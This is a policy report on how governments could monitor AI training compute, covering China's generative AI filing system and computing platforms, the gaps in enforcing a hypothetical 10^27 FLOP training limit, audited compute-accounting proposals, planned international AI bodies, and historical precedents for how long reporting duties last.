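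For generative AI, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the filing steps. A company gets a form from the provincial office and assesses its own service. It then submits the form with its assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labeling training data, test questions and list of blocked keywords. It also provides test accounts with and without the company's extra content filters, so officials can see how the model behaves without them.

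The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the model or the paperwork and submits again. Once the provincial office approves, the national CAC does its own review and issues a filing number if the company passes. A company that fails the national review has to start over.

The CAC does not publish its tests. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, and some said the agency had outsourced testing to other institutions. The interviewees also gave different accounts of whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents, though according to the Guangzhou guide, the offices do run tests. All the interviewees expected the tests to focus on content, since the Interim Measures require output to reflect "core socialist values".

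Official standards give some idea of what reviewers look for. TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out basic security requirements for generative AI. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a national standard on the same subject from the market regulator, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its three chapters of requirements cover training data, model security and the provider's safety measures, and none is about computing power.

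### What the lists show

Companies in the algorithm register publish a short account of how their algorithm works, where they use it and why. For generative AI, the CAC publishes lists of the services it has accepted, with their filing numbers. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), also requires an application to show users the name and number of the filed model behind it. An outsider can therefore trace many products to a model, which would be hard with the EU's planned list.

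The lists are growing quickly. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. By the end of 2025 it had 748 generative AI services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It added 446 services in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 in September and October. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) put registered applications at 731 at the end of August, so that figure rose by almost a third in two months.

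*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study of the lists by the consultancy Trivium China, treats them as a good source on China's AI industry. They are less useful for counting training runs, because several services can use one model and the lists leave out applications that the CAC has not accepted. Companies rarely fail permanently, because they can adjust their models and apply again.

Companies that don't complete the required paperwork can lose access to customers. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 applications related to ChatGPT because they lacked the required permits. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, quote the store's explanation, which cited the deep synthesis rules. Merits & Tree report that in the first stage of a 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its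 rules. App stores make this kind of enforcement easier, but they have no role when a developer never releases its model.

### Chips and training compute in the filings

The public lists contain no figures on training compute, chips or data centers, though the confidential files might. The Guangzhou guide says companies must supply information on training data and how the algorithm works. It does not mention computing power, but it also does not include the form that companies fill in.

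Peking University collects much more through its *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form for AI projects on campus. Project teams report how many chips they use for training and who made the chips. If they rent computing power, they must name the supplier, say whether it is private, state-owned or foreign, and give the province or country where the machines are. They must also state the amount of training data, in tokens for text. The form covers projects still in development and records their expected release date.

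It is unclear whether the CAC's form has the same questions. But Peking University asks for the CAC filing number of any model a project builds on, so it may have designed its form with the national system in mind.

Even these answers would not be enough to calculate training compute, because companies don't have to give the number of parameters or the length of the run on the form. Chinese officials could get either figure by adding one box, so they could start collecting training compute with very little extra paperwork, at least from companies that already file.

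### Models that never reach the public

The larger gap is that the Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and use it only for its own research without having to file anything with the CAC.

According to Bit Wise, the news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models and that about 45% of them had completed the filing. Roughly 170 were therefore not on the list. Some were probably waiting for approval, but academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

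The boundary is also uncertain for products sold only to businesses. Some insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public" broadly enough to include a few of them. A company can launch a model abroad while it waits for approval at home.

Even when a company files a model, the CAC may first hear of the training run months after it ended, because the company needs a finished model before it can hand over test accounts. The European Commission, by contrast, may get notice at about the time training starts.

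### The state's count of computing power

China counts its computing power mainly to use it better. The state research institute CAICT found that some AI data centers were much busier than others, and that those built by local governments or state-backed companies often fell short of their potential (*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）*, 2025). US export controls on chips give China another reason not to leave machines idle.

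Two national platforms now do this work. On 13 September 2026, the organizers of an industry conference announced that the China Computing Power Platform, which operates under the industry ministry's guidance, could monitor computing power nationwide. Zhou (2026) writes in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, that the platform connects the platforms of 31 provinces. It is also a marketplace with more than 10,000 registered companies and over 2,000 computing products.

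The National Data Administration, which works with the economic planning agency, runs a separate trial platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power. More than 20 organizations that allocate computing power had joined by late August, and the platform was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS of AI computing, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, measured here in 16-bit arithmetic, so the total is equivalent to about 1.45 million H100s.

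The national total in June was 2,185 EFLOPS, or 2.185 million PFLOPS, up 177% in a year (Xinhua's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026)). The trial platform therefore covered at most about:

1.45 million ÷ 2.185 million ≈ 66%

If growth continued at the same rate over the summer, the share in late August was closer to 56%. Even on the higher estimate, the platform did not cover computing capacity equivalent to 735,000 H100s, enough for seven clusters at the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order. The industry ministry's platform may cover some of this capacity, but its coverage is described only as national, without a percentage.

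Little information is public beyond these totals. Neither agency appears to have published a list of sites with their owners and users, or explained how fully it monitors the clusters that private companies keep for their own use. A scheduling platform should have a record of which customer got which machines in the deals it arranges, but a developer that trains in its own data center doesn't need to use one.

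Shanghai's records suggest how officials could learn more about who uses AI computing. To join the city's directory of recommended firms, a computing supplier must connect its data center to a municipal platform that monitors energy efficiency (the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知* (2025)). Companies that rent AI computing to develop models can claim a subsidy, and their suppliers can file the claims through a city scheduling platform (the commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026)). The city could learn from these claims who rents from whom, and how much. But the subsidy excludes computing rented from an affiliated company, and applying is voluntary.

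China could also collect information through a compulsory survey. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), a national survey of data resources, relies on the Statistics Law, which requires companies to answer truthfully and on time. The law also forbids any non-statistical use of answers that identify a company, so officials who wanted to use them to enforce a limit on training would face much the same obstacle as with the planned American energy survey.

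### Plans for a national AI law

China still has no single national law on AI. The justice minister said in March 2026 that the government would speed up research on legislation, and in July the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to make the legislative process faster (TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*).

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of a department at the commission, gave more detail on 3 November, describing two lines of work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). One is a comprehensive basic law that draws on China's experience so far. The other is a set of laws on particular uses of AI and on the data, computing power and algorithms they all need, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

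The standards could matter more for monitoring than the basic law. A life cycle includes training, so a standard could require developers to record or report a run while it is under way, whereas developers now file only after training. Wang did not announce such a duty or a compute threshold. The planned law on computing power may be about supply and have little to do with oversight, because the verb Wang used for it, *baozhang*, means to safeguard or guarantee.

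Wang also called for countries to work on common safety standards and warn one another about software flaws and risks, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标* (2026). That would be easier if each government knew what its own companies were training.

### A reusable tool or a system of censorship

Scholars disagree about how much power the filing system gives the state. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their security assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence on public chatbots supports Sheehan's view. The Guangzhou guide describes two rounds of review before a company gets its number, and Bit Wise concludes that officials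 can keep a model offline. Zhang's description better fits applications that call a model that has already been filed.

Sheehan has also argued that regulators can reuse the algorithm register, which makes each later rule easier to write and enforce. The history since 2022 supports this. Bit Wise adds that a licensing system could become a strong tool for governing frontier AI risks. Officials already get access to models before release, without the company's extra filters, and testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would need the same access.

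Those who see the system mainly as content control can point to nearly everything companies submit, from blocked keywords to test questions. The duty to file depends on whether a service can influence public opinion, not on how dangerous the model is or how much computing went into it. Reviewers who are good at spotting forbidden political answers may also know little about biology or hacking. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the volume of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. The list has grown more than sixfold since August 2024.

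The reusable part is therefore pre-release model testing. Monitoring training would require a different trigger, such as the start of a large run or the purchase of a large cluster, and the CAC's rules have neither.

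## What the collected information could contribute to enforcing a limit on training

Governments in China, the United States and Europe set up these records for purposes other than limiting AI training. To see how useful the records would be for enforcing a limit, suppose countries agreed to ban any training run above 10^27 FLOP. That is ten times the threshold in the American state laws and a hundred times the European one.

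At 40% utilization, a run of that size takes about 690 million H100-hours and costs about $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. The developer with 16,000 H100s in the earlier examples would need five years to complete it, and the site where Epoch AI inferred that 110,000 GB200s were running would need about 105 days. If training compute has kept growing as fast as Erben and colleagues estimated, the largest runs in December 2026 are already at or slightly above the limit. The ban would then affect almost only the next models of a few leading companies.

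### What an authority would have to know

The authority would need to know where the large clusters are, who controls them as owner or tenant, what the chips are running, and how much total compute each training run uses. It would also need evidence outside the developer's control.

Timing matters as well. An authority that learns of an illegal run afterwards can fine the company, but by then the model exists.

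| Duty or record | For whom | Where the chips are | Who controls them | What they run | Total compute of a run | Evidence independent of the developer | Before or after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer and cluster reports (revoked) | US companies above the thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only that it exceeds 10^26 | No | Before |
| US cloud customer reports (never in force) | Foreign customers of US clouds | No | The tenant | Yes | An estimate | Yes, from the cloud provider | Usually before |
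| US remote-access licenses (in force) | Customers from Macau and embargoed countries who rent abroad | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, from the exporter or data center | Before |
| EU notice (in force) | Providers of models for the EU market | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the Commission investigates | Around the start |
| State laws (California's in force, two from 2027) | Mainly large developers | No | No | Only at release | No | No | After |
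| Early access under the June 2026 order (voluntary) | Developers that take part | No | No | The model | No known question | Tests of the model only | After |
| EU energy database (in force) | Data centers of at least 500 kW | Yes | The owner | No | An upper limit | Yes, if the developer does not run the site | After |
| US energy survey (proposed) | Data centers of at least 1 MW | For statistics only | For statistics only | No | For statistics only | For statistics only | After |
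| Chinese AI service filings (in force) | Services open to the public in China | No | No | The finished model | No known question | Tests of the model only | After |
| Chinese computing platforms (operating) | Sites that have joined | Probably | Partly | No sign of it | No | Partly | During and after |

Among the duties in force, only the EU notice gives an authority the total compute of a run, and it comes early enough to be useful. If the owner of the 110,000 GB200s finished its estimate on the first day of training, it would have to notify the Commission by day 14. The run would pass 10^27 FLOP around day 105, so officials would have about three months to act. They would need a new legal power to act, because a provider does not need permission to continue a large run.

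The United States has much less information. If the 2023 duty and the 2024 cloud proposal had both been in force, the Commerce Department would have known about American companies' largest clusters and planned training runs, and about foreign customers' large runs. The rules still in force mainly concern Chinese customers of data centers abroad.

Energy records would help more with this limit than with a lower one. Even on GB200s at 60% utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 370 gigawatt-hours. A site that averaged less than 42 megawatts over a year could not have completed the run alone in that year, so an inspector could set aside most data centers. That cutoff is close to the 50-megawatt threshold in the draft American grid standards.

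The records are hard to combine because a company's EU notice does not have to name the data center it used, and the energy database does not have to name the tenant. Adding one question to either form would connect the two. US law would generally stop energy statisticians from passing the answers they collect to export-control officials, and China's statistics law has a similar restriction.

### The main gaps

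Most of the figures on training come from developers. Under a reporting duty, a company that understates its compute saves itself some paperwork and perhaps some safety obligations. Under a ban, it would get a model that its law-abiding competitors could not have. A limit therefore needs much better checks than a notice does, and also more exact numbers. The EU's 30% tolerance would let a developer report 9 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that really took 1.17 × 10^27. An authority could deal with this by demanding a detailed count for any run whose reported total exceeded:

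10^27 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The count would also have to follow the same rules everywhere. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in the accounting could create loopholes. They propose seven principles meant to reduce gaming, avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, and make the results consistent between companies and countries. The EU counts discarded synthetic data and leaves out safety testing, while the US order of 2023 settled neither point. Under an international limit, such differences could make the same run legal in one country and illegal in another.

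Foreign facilities are a bigger problem than careless calculations. Each government can compel only companies within its jurisdiction to report, and a cluster in a country with no reporting duty may not appear in any official record unless its owner needed an American export license. Researchers using satellite images find some of these sites, but they cannot see what the chips are doing.

Rival governments would also want evidence that does not come from each other. American officials would be unlikely to trust a Chinese developer's figures just because a Chinese ministry had checked them, and Chinese officials would be just as wary of figures checked by the NSA. The table's column on independent evidence therefore overstates what would count as independent in an agreement between states. Satellite images and visits by foreign inspectors would be more convincing than anything a national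 office collects from its own country's companies.

A limit on training runs also doesn't cover the computing that a company uses to run a finished model. The EU and the three states count later fine-tuning toward a model's total, but not this computing. It can matter a great deal, because many models perform better when they have more computing to work through a problem, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would be legal however much hardware its owner then used to run it.

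Models that a company does not release are the hardest for regulators to detect. China's filing rules exempt them, the EU duty mostly exempts them too, and the US states ask about the risks of internal use but not about the size of the training run. Only the revoked US duty required developers to describe a planned run whether or not they intended to release the model. This gap is serious for a ban because a company can use an unreleased model to do research.

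### Whether training compute is a good measure of danger

Critics of compute thresholds make two main complaints: the thresholds go out of date, and they miss small models that are dangerous.

The counts support the first complaint. Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. Far fewer have passed 10^26, and probably only a handful, if any, have passed 10^27. But if frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in 17 to 20 months. A threshold that covers only the leading model when lawmakers adopt it would by then cover models trained with a tenth of the compute of the new leading model.

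A fixed limit on training would become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train today, and would be illegal under the hypothetical limit, would take 10^27 FLOP in two years and no longer exceed it. Officials would have to lower the limit over time to keep it effective, but raise a reporting threshold to keep the number of reports manageable, so an agreement that used one number for both would soon fail at one of them.

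The second complaint is also fair. Pinsent Masons gave DeepSeek as an example, and the 2023 order set its threshold for biological models at one ten-thousandth of the hypothetical limit, so the ban would not affect such models.

Defenders reply that compute is an easy first filter to apply. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas the classified test under the June 2026 order needs a working model. Some false alarms are acceptable in a first filter because someone then examines the selected models more closely. The EU's enforcement unit has only 36 people, so it needs some filter of this kind.

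A compute threshold can be a rough measure of danger if crossing it only triggers a notice, because regulators can then look more closely at the model. This defense is weaker for a ban, which involves no closer look. A ban above 10^27 FLOP would prohibit a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and allow a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^26. The better argument for defining a ban by compute is that states could check compliance. Two rival governments might never agree on whether a model is dangerous, but both can count the chips used and the hours they ran.

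In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, raises a different objection to limiting only the size of training runs. Companies would keep improving their algorithms while the limit was in force. The unused improvements would pile up, and capabilities could jump when a government eventually approved a larger run. Rivals might also steal the improvements. Lifland would therefore limit the total computing that companies use for AI research, which would require an authority to know far more than how much computing each run used.

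### Audited compute accounts

In November 2026, Lifland's colleagues Dean and Larsen published a plan for collecting that information, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It proposes that AI companies account for all the computing they use, somewhat as they account for money, and that an outside auditor check the accounts. They use "pacing" to mean deliberately delaying the point at which AI reaches a given level of ability.

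A company would first log every job that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time window, and the code and data. It would also list any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs the job triggered. For jobs that answer customers' questions, the log would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used in training. The company would keep transcripts too, except for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain.

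The company would then convert different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. At the peak speeds used earlier, one GB200-hour would count as 2.5 H100-hours. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware stood idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, 66% of computing capacity goes toward better capabilities, 19% toward other customer use, 4% toward safeguards, and 4% toward other research, while 7% is idle.

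The company would publish these shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks. It would also publish its method, its chip conversion rates, an estimate of its error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it labeled as unrelated to capabilities. An auditor would pick these projects at random, with larger ones having a higher chance of being picked.

Dean and Larsen want companies to start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires them to publish and follow. They see this as a stopgap and want companies to report the figures in financial reports, or under a regulation with real penalties, as soon as possible. They are right to want this soon, because SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.1% of what a 10^27 FLOP training run would cost.

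The accounts are meant to make a cap on research computing enforceable. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough and should be used to build a more durable policy. They say they are not very confident in any given detail.

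They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. Companies have yet to build such a system, so this estimate is best treated as a design goal.

Even if auditors achieved it, 6% of a very large company's computing is a lot. If the error applies to all the computing a company uses in a year, it could equal an entire run of 10^27 FLOP at a company with:

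690 million H100-hours ÷ (0.06 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.3 million H100s

The site with 110,000 GB200s is equivalent to about 275,000 H100s, so a company would need fewer than five such sites to reach this size. The accounts would probably work better for the hypothetical limit than this suggests. One very large run that occupies a cluster for months should be easier to recognize than thousands of mislabeled small experiments. Auditors could also mostly avoid deciding what counts as "capabilities" research, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define. But they would have to work out which jobs belonged to the same run, because the proposed entries for research jobs do not name a model.

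Lifland says auditors would have to check that the computing they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other computing they cannot see. Lifland considers both checks necessary even for a rule that companies must get approval before a training run. Existing records could help with the second check, because an auditor could compare a company's declared chips with export licenses, electricity use and satellite estimates. The records are of almost no use for the first check, since no government holds detailed logs of what companies run.

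The logs would contain a company's code, data sources and many customers' conversations, so a spy who gained access to them would learn far more than from an EU notice. That is a reason to keep the logs at the company, where auditors can inspect them, and to give governments only the totals.

A complete halt would be easier to verify than a cap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing ones. Any large training run would be a violation, so officials would not need precise measurements. But a halt would cost the companies more and be harder for governments to agree on.

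Technology that confirms what chips are running, without revealing a company's secrets, could eventually take over some of the auditors' work. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that this technology is not ready. On this account, countries that agreed to stop training now would probably have to close their data centers and check on one another with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen, which would make a treaty easier to accept.

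The policy analyst Anton Leicht is wary of a pause but expects governments to try to slow AI sooner or later. Leicht warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that unless somebody works out the enforcement now, policymakers will adopt a flawed approach when they need one. The federal reporting duty supports the case for preparing early. Commerce could start collecting information quickly after the 2023 order largely because BIS was already set up to send out surveys.

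### The international bodies proposed in 2026

An international limit would also need someone to receive each country's figures. Three proposals for international oversight appeared in the last months of 2026, but none publicly includes compute data.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. Finland and Norway led the call, which asks for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

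Verification is the part closest to compute monitoring, but the signatories did not specify what the institution would verify. Their choice of capability thresholds suggests they had tests on models in mind. An institution that met only when a model passed such a test would learn of the training run too late to prevent it.

Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that the number of signatory countries had risen to 26 within days, without the United States or China. The American government was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The signatories still have some leverage over hardware, because they include the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which host data centers. They could share records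 of what is on their territory, but most of the largest training runs take place elsewhere.

Canada, which signed the statement, has its own plan for a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already discussed a safety organization with foreign counterparts in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Uuk notes that the open letter asking the EU to verify companies' compute figures also asked it to support the board.

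Canada does not appear to have said what information the board would receive. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney once chaired. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial regulators but cannot bind them. If the new board worked the same way, it could pool figures on training compute only where national regulators already collected them and were allowed to share them. At present, it would have little to pool beyond the EU's notices.

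Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles: humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be kept from bad actors. The government has not proposed a new international body or mentioned reports on compute.

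One clear advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China are both members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) treats their support as essential to the British plan. The EU has also renewed its efforts, hoping that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will make an agreement easier. Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report quotes no commitment from Washington, and the Commission's president expects work with Congress to take time.

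The most immediate opportunity to use compute data is in a set of proposed international technical standards. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of them before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The standards could include a common way to count training compute and a duty to declare planned runs. Governments could adopt both without first agreeing on a limit.

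## Why some reporting duties last and others lapse

A common international count of training compute would depend on national reporting duties that stay in force for years, but the US federal duty lasted less than fifteen months. Political scientists have measured how long executive orders, laws and agencies survive. Older reporting systems for banks, nuclear material and company owners add some evidence on why such duties grow or shrink.

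### How long orders and programs survive

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but presidents leave most orders in place. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) analyzed orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 and attributed how long they lasted to each order's features and to changes in the political climate. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders, and found that about 74% are never revoked.

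The average executive order has an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. The risk rises by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president is from the other party, and by about 3 points if the order was signed while one party held both the White House and Congress. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed Order 14110, so only the first increase applies, and its risk under Trump would be roughly 15%. These averages are a poor guide to this case, because they include thousands of routine orders and Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal this one.

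Presidents of the signer's own party carried out most revocations, and the signer carried out 29% of all revocations, so party conflict explains less than one might expect. Presidents revoked 30% of most kinds of orders, but only 21% of those that release, move or assign government property or staff, such as by selling land or building a border wall. Canceling such an order does not bring back the land or take down the wall, so a successor gains less from it. An order that only sets up a reporting procedure leaves nothing as lasting, and a successor can easily stop the next report.

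A reporting duty can also fail without being formally revoked. Trump's 2021 order on identifying cloud customers has not been revoked, but Commerce has never put its main requirement into effect.

For federal spending programs, the best-known figures come from a 2010 study by Berry, Burden and Howell. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), report its finding that a program has a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly declines. The risk is higher when the Congress that inherits a program differs in party makeup from the one that created it. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the yearly chance of a program either ending or changing form is 4 to 5% in that first decade. Over ten years, these rates add up to:

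1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% of programs ended

1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 34%, or 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%, ended or changed

A reporting duty probably faces worse odds than a spending program, because nobody receives money from it.

Age may also protect less than these figures suggest. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, a study of how governments close agencies, assumes that politicians end an agency only after they have learned about it. Its model predicts that the risk of closure does not simply fall as an agency gets older. If that is right, a new duty may be fairly safe at first because its opponents have not yet looked at it closely, and surviving its first years is weak evidence that it will last.

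### How a policy gains defenders

Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two ways a policy changes the politics around it. It gives people resources and incentives, and it gives them information and cues about how to see an issue. US pensioners, for example, became the country's most politically active age group after Social Security gave them an income to defend. His *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) analyzes the resulting momentum, in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive and a change of course harder.

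Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* compared reforms that lasted with reforms that eroded, in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines, and concluded that the lasting ones broke up the existing alignment of interest groups. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the board that had shielded them from competition. The tax reform of 1986 did not change Congress's procedures, and lobbyists gradually filled the tax code with loopholes again.

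Patashnik and Zelizer add that a policy is in danger if its benefits are small or come late. Social Security began collecting payroll taxes in 1937 but was due to start monthly pensions only in 1942. Its supporters grew worried, so Congress moved the payments up to 1940. Laws that pass by large majorities can also be repealed. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older people, but it repealed the law about a year later after opponents misled many beneficiaries about what they would pay.

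Compute reporting does badly on most of these tests. Its main benefit depends on having a limit to enforce, and the companies that bear the cost keep all their lobbying power. Its most likely defenders are people who use the data at work or earn a living from collecting it, such as investigators, auditors and compliance firms. Companies that already report may also want their rivals to do the same. Patashnik and Zelizer note that when reforms with widely spread benefits last, it is often partly because service providers defend the income they earn from them.

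### Bank reporting since 1970

The customer checks proposed for cloud companies are modeled on rules imposed on American banks over several decades. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were depositing large sums of cash. The Act required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, according to the *BSA Timeline* from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that now administers the Act.

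Many banks ignored the duty at first. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transfers, and a year later, amid concern about drug trafficking, Congress made money laundering a crime. The Treasury created FinCEN in 1990 because investigators lacked the staff and analysis to use the reports well. A 1992 law extended the duty to suspicious transactions. After the September 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act required banks to verify the identity of anyone opening an account, and a 2016 rule required them to find out who owns the companies they serve.

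The agency that analyzes the reports came 20 years after the first reporting duty, and customer identification came 31 years after it. Each new law amended the old one, so Congress did not have to start from nothing. By 2001 banks also had compliance departments, software suppliers and specialist lawyers, who had little reason to want the rules repealed. This is the best precedent for the view that partial duties accumulate, though the process took three decades and several crises.

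The cash threshold also shows that a fixed number can stay in force long after it stops serving its purpose. It stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century while prices rose about eightfold, so the duty covered ever smaller transactions in real terms. Frontier training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed compute threshold falls eightfold relative to frontier training runs in 16 to 18 months.

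### Nuclear safeguards since 1957

Nuclear safeguards are checks that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, at first applied them to individual facilities, usually because the country supplying the fuel or equipment insisted. Its 1961 system covered only reactors under 100 megawatts of thermal power. The agency extended it to larger reactors in 1964 and to other kinds of plant later in the decade.

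The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, committed its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Inspectors now checked a country's whole declared stock against their own measurements, but they looked mainly at sites the government had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member, had secretly been working to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA visited regularly to check declared material.

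In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare far more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. They also give inspectors wider access and let them take environmental samples. More than 130 states have brought it into force. The protocol is voluntary, and a government can leave the system, as North Korea did when it expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month.

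Countries accepted nuclear safeguards partly because they wanted reactors and fuel that only a few suppliers could sell. Chip exports give the United States similar leverage over foreign data centers, but not over the companies that train models domestically, which probably do most of the largest runs.

### The US register of company owners

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 with support from both parties. It required many companies to tell FinCEN who really owned or controlled them, to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. A bank's own checks under the 2016 rule began only when a company opened an account.

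FinCEN issued its reporting rule in September 2022 and gave existing companies until 1 January 2025 to file. Four weeks before that deadline, a federal court in Texas blocked the law nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted the order on 23 January 2025, and a second nationwide order ended on 18 February. Trump had returned to office by then, and the Treasury stopped enforcing the duty against American companies on 2 March. On 26 March it exempted them through FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

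The Treasury relied on the statute, which let the Secretary exempt any class of companies if reports from them "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful to investigators. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security had to agree in writing, and both did. FinCEN then expected an average of 11,667 companies a year to report, all foreign. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) says the exemption covers 99.9% of businesses.

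Cost was the main official reason for the cut. FinCEN had put the labor cost of initial reports at $21.7 billion in the first year, and it estimated that the cut would save about $9 billion a year from then on. Companies had already borne roughly 40% of the first-year costs, also about $9 billion, but they did not defend the register, since filing had brought them no benefit.

In August 2026, the Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The law firm McDermott describes the deletion as a one-time cleanup. *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that FinCEN does not expect to delete information filed more than 180 days after the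 rule's publication and will not confirm individual deletions.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption and halt the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting records. The Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to the Act itself, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The statute is therefore still in force, but the register it created contains almost no American companies. If the deletion goes ahead, a later government could restore the duty with a new rule but would have to collect the records again.

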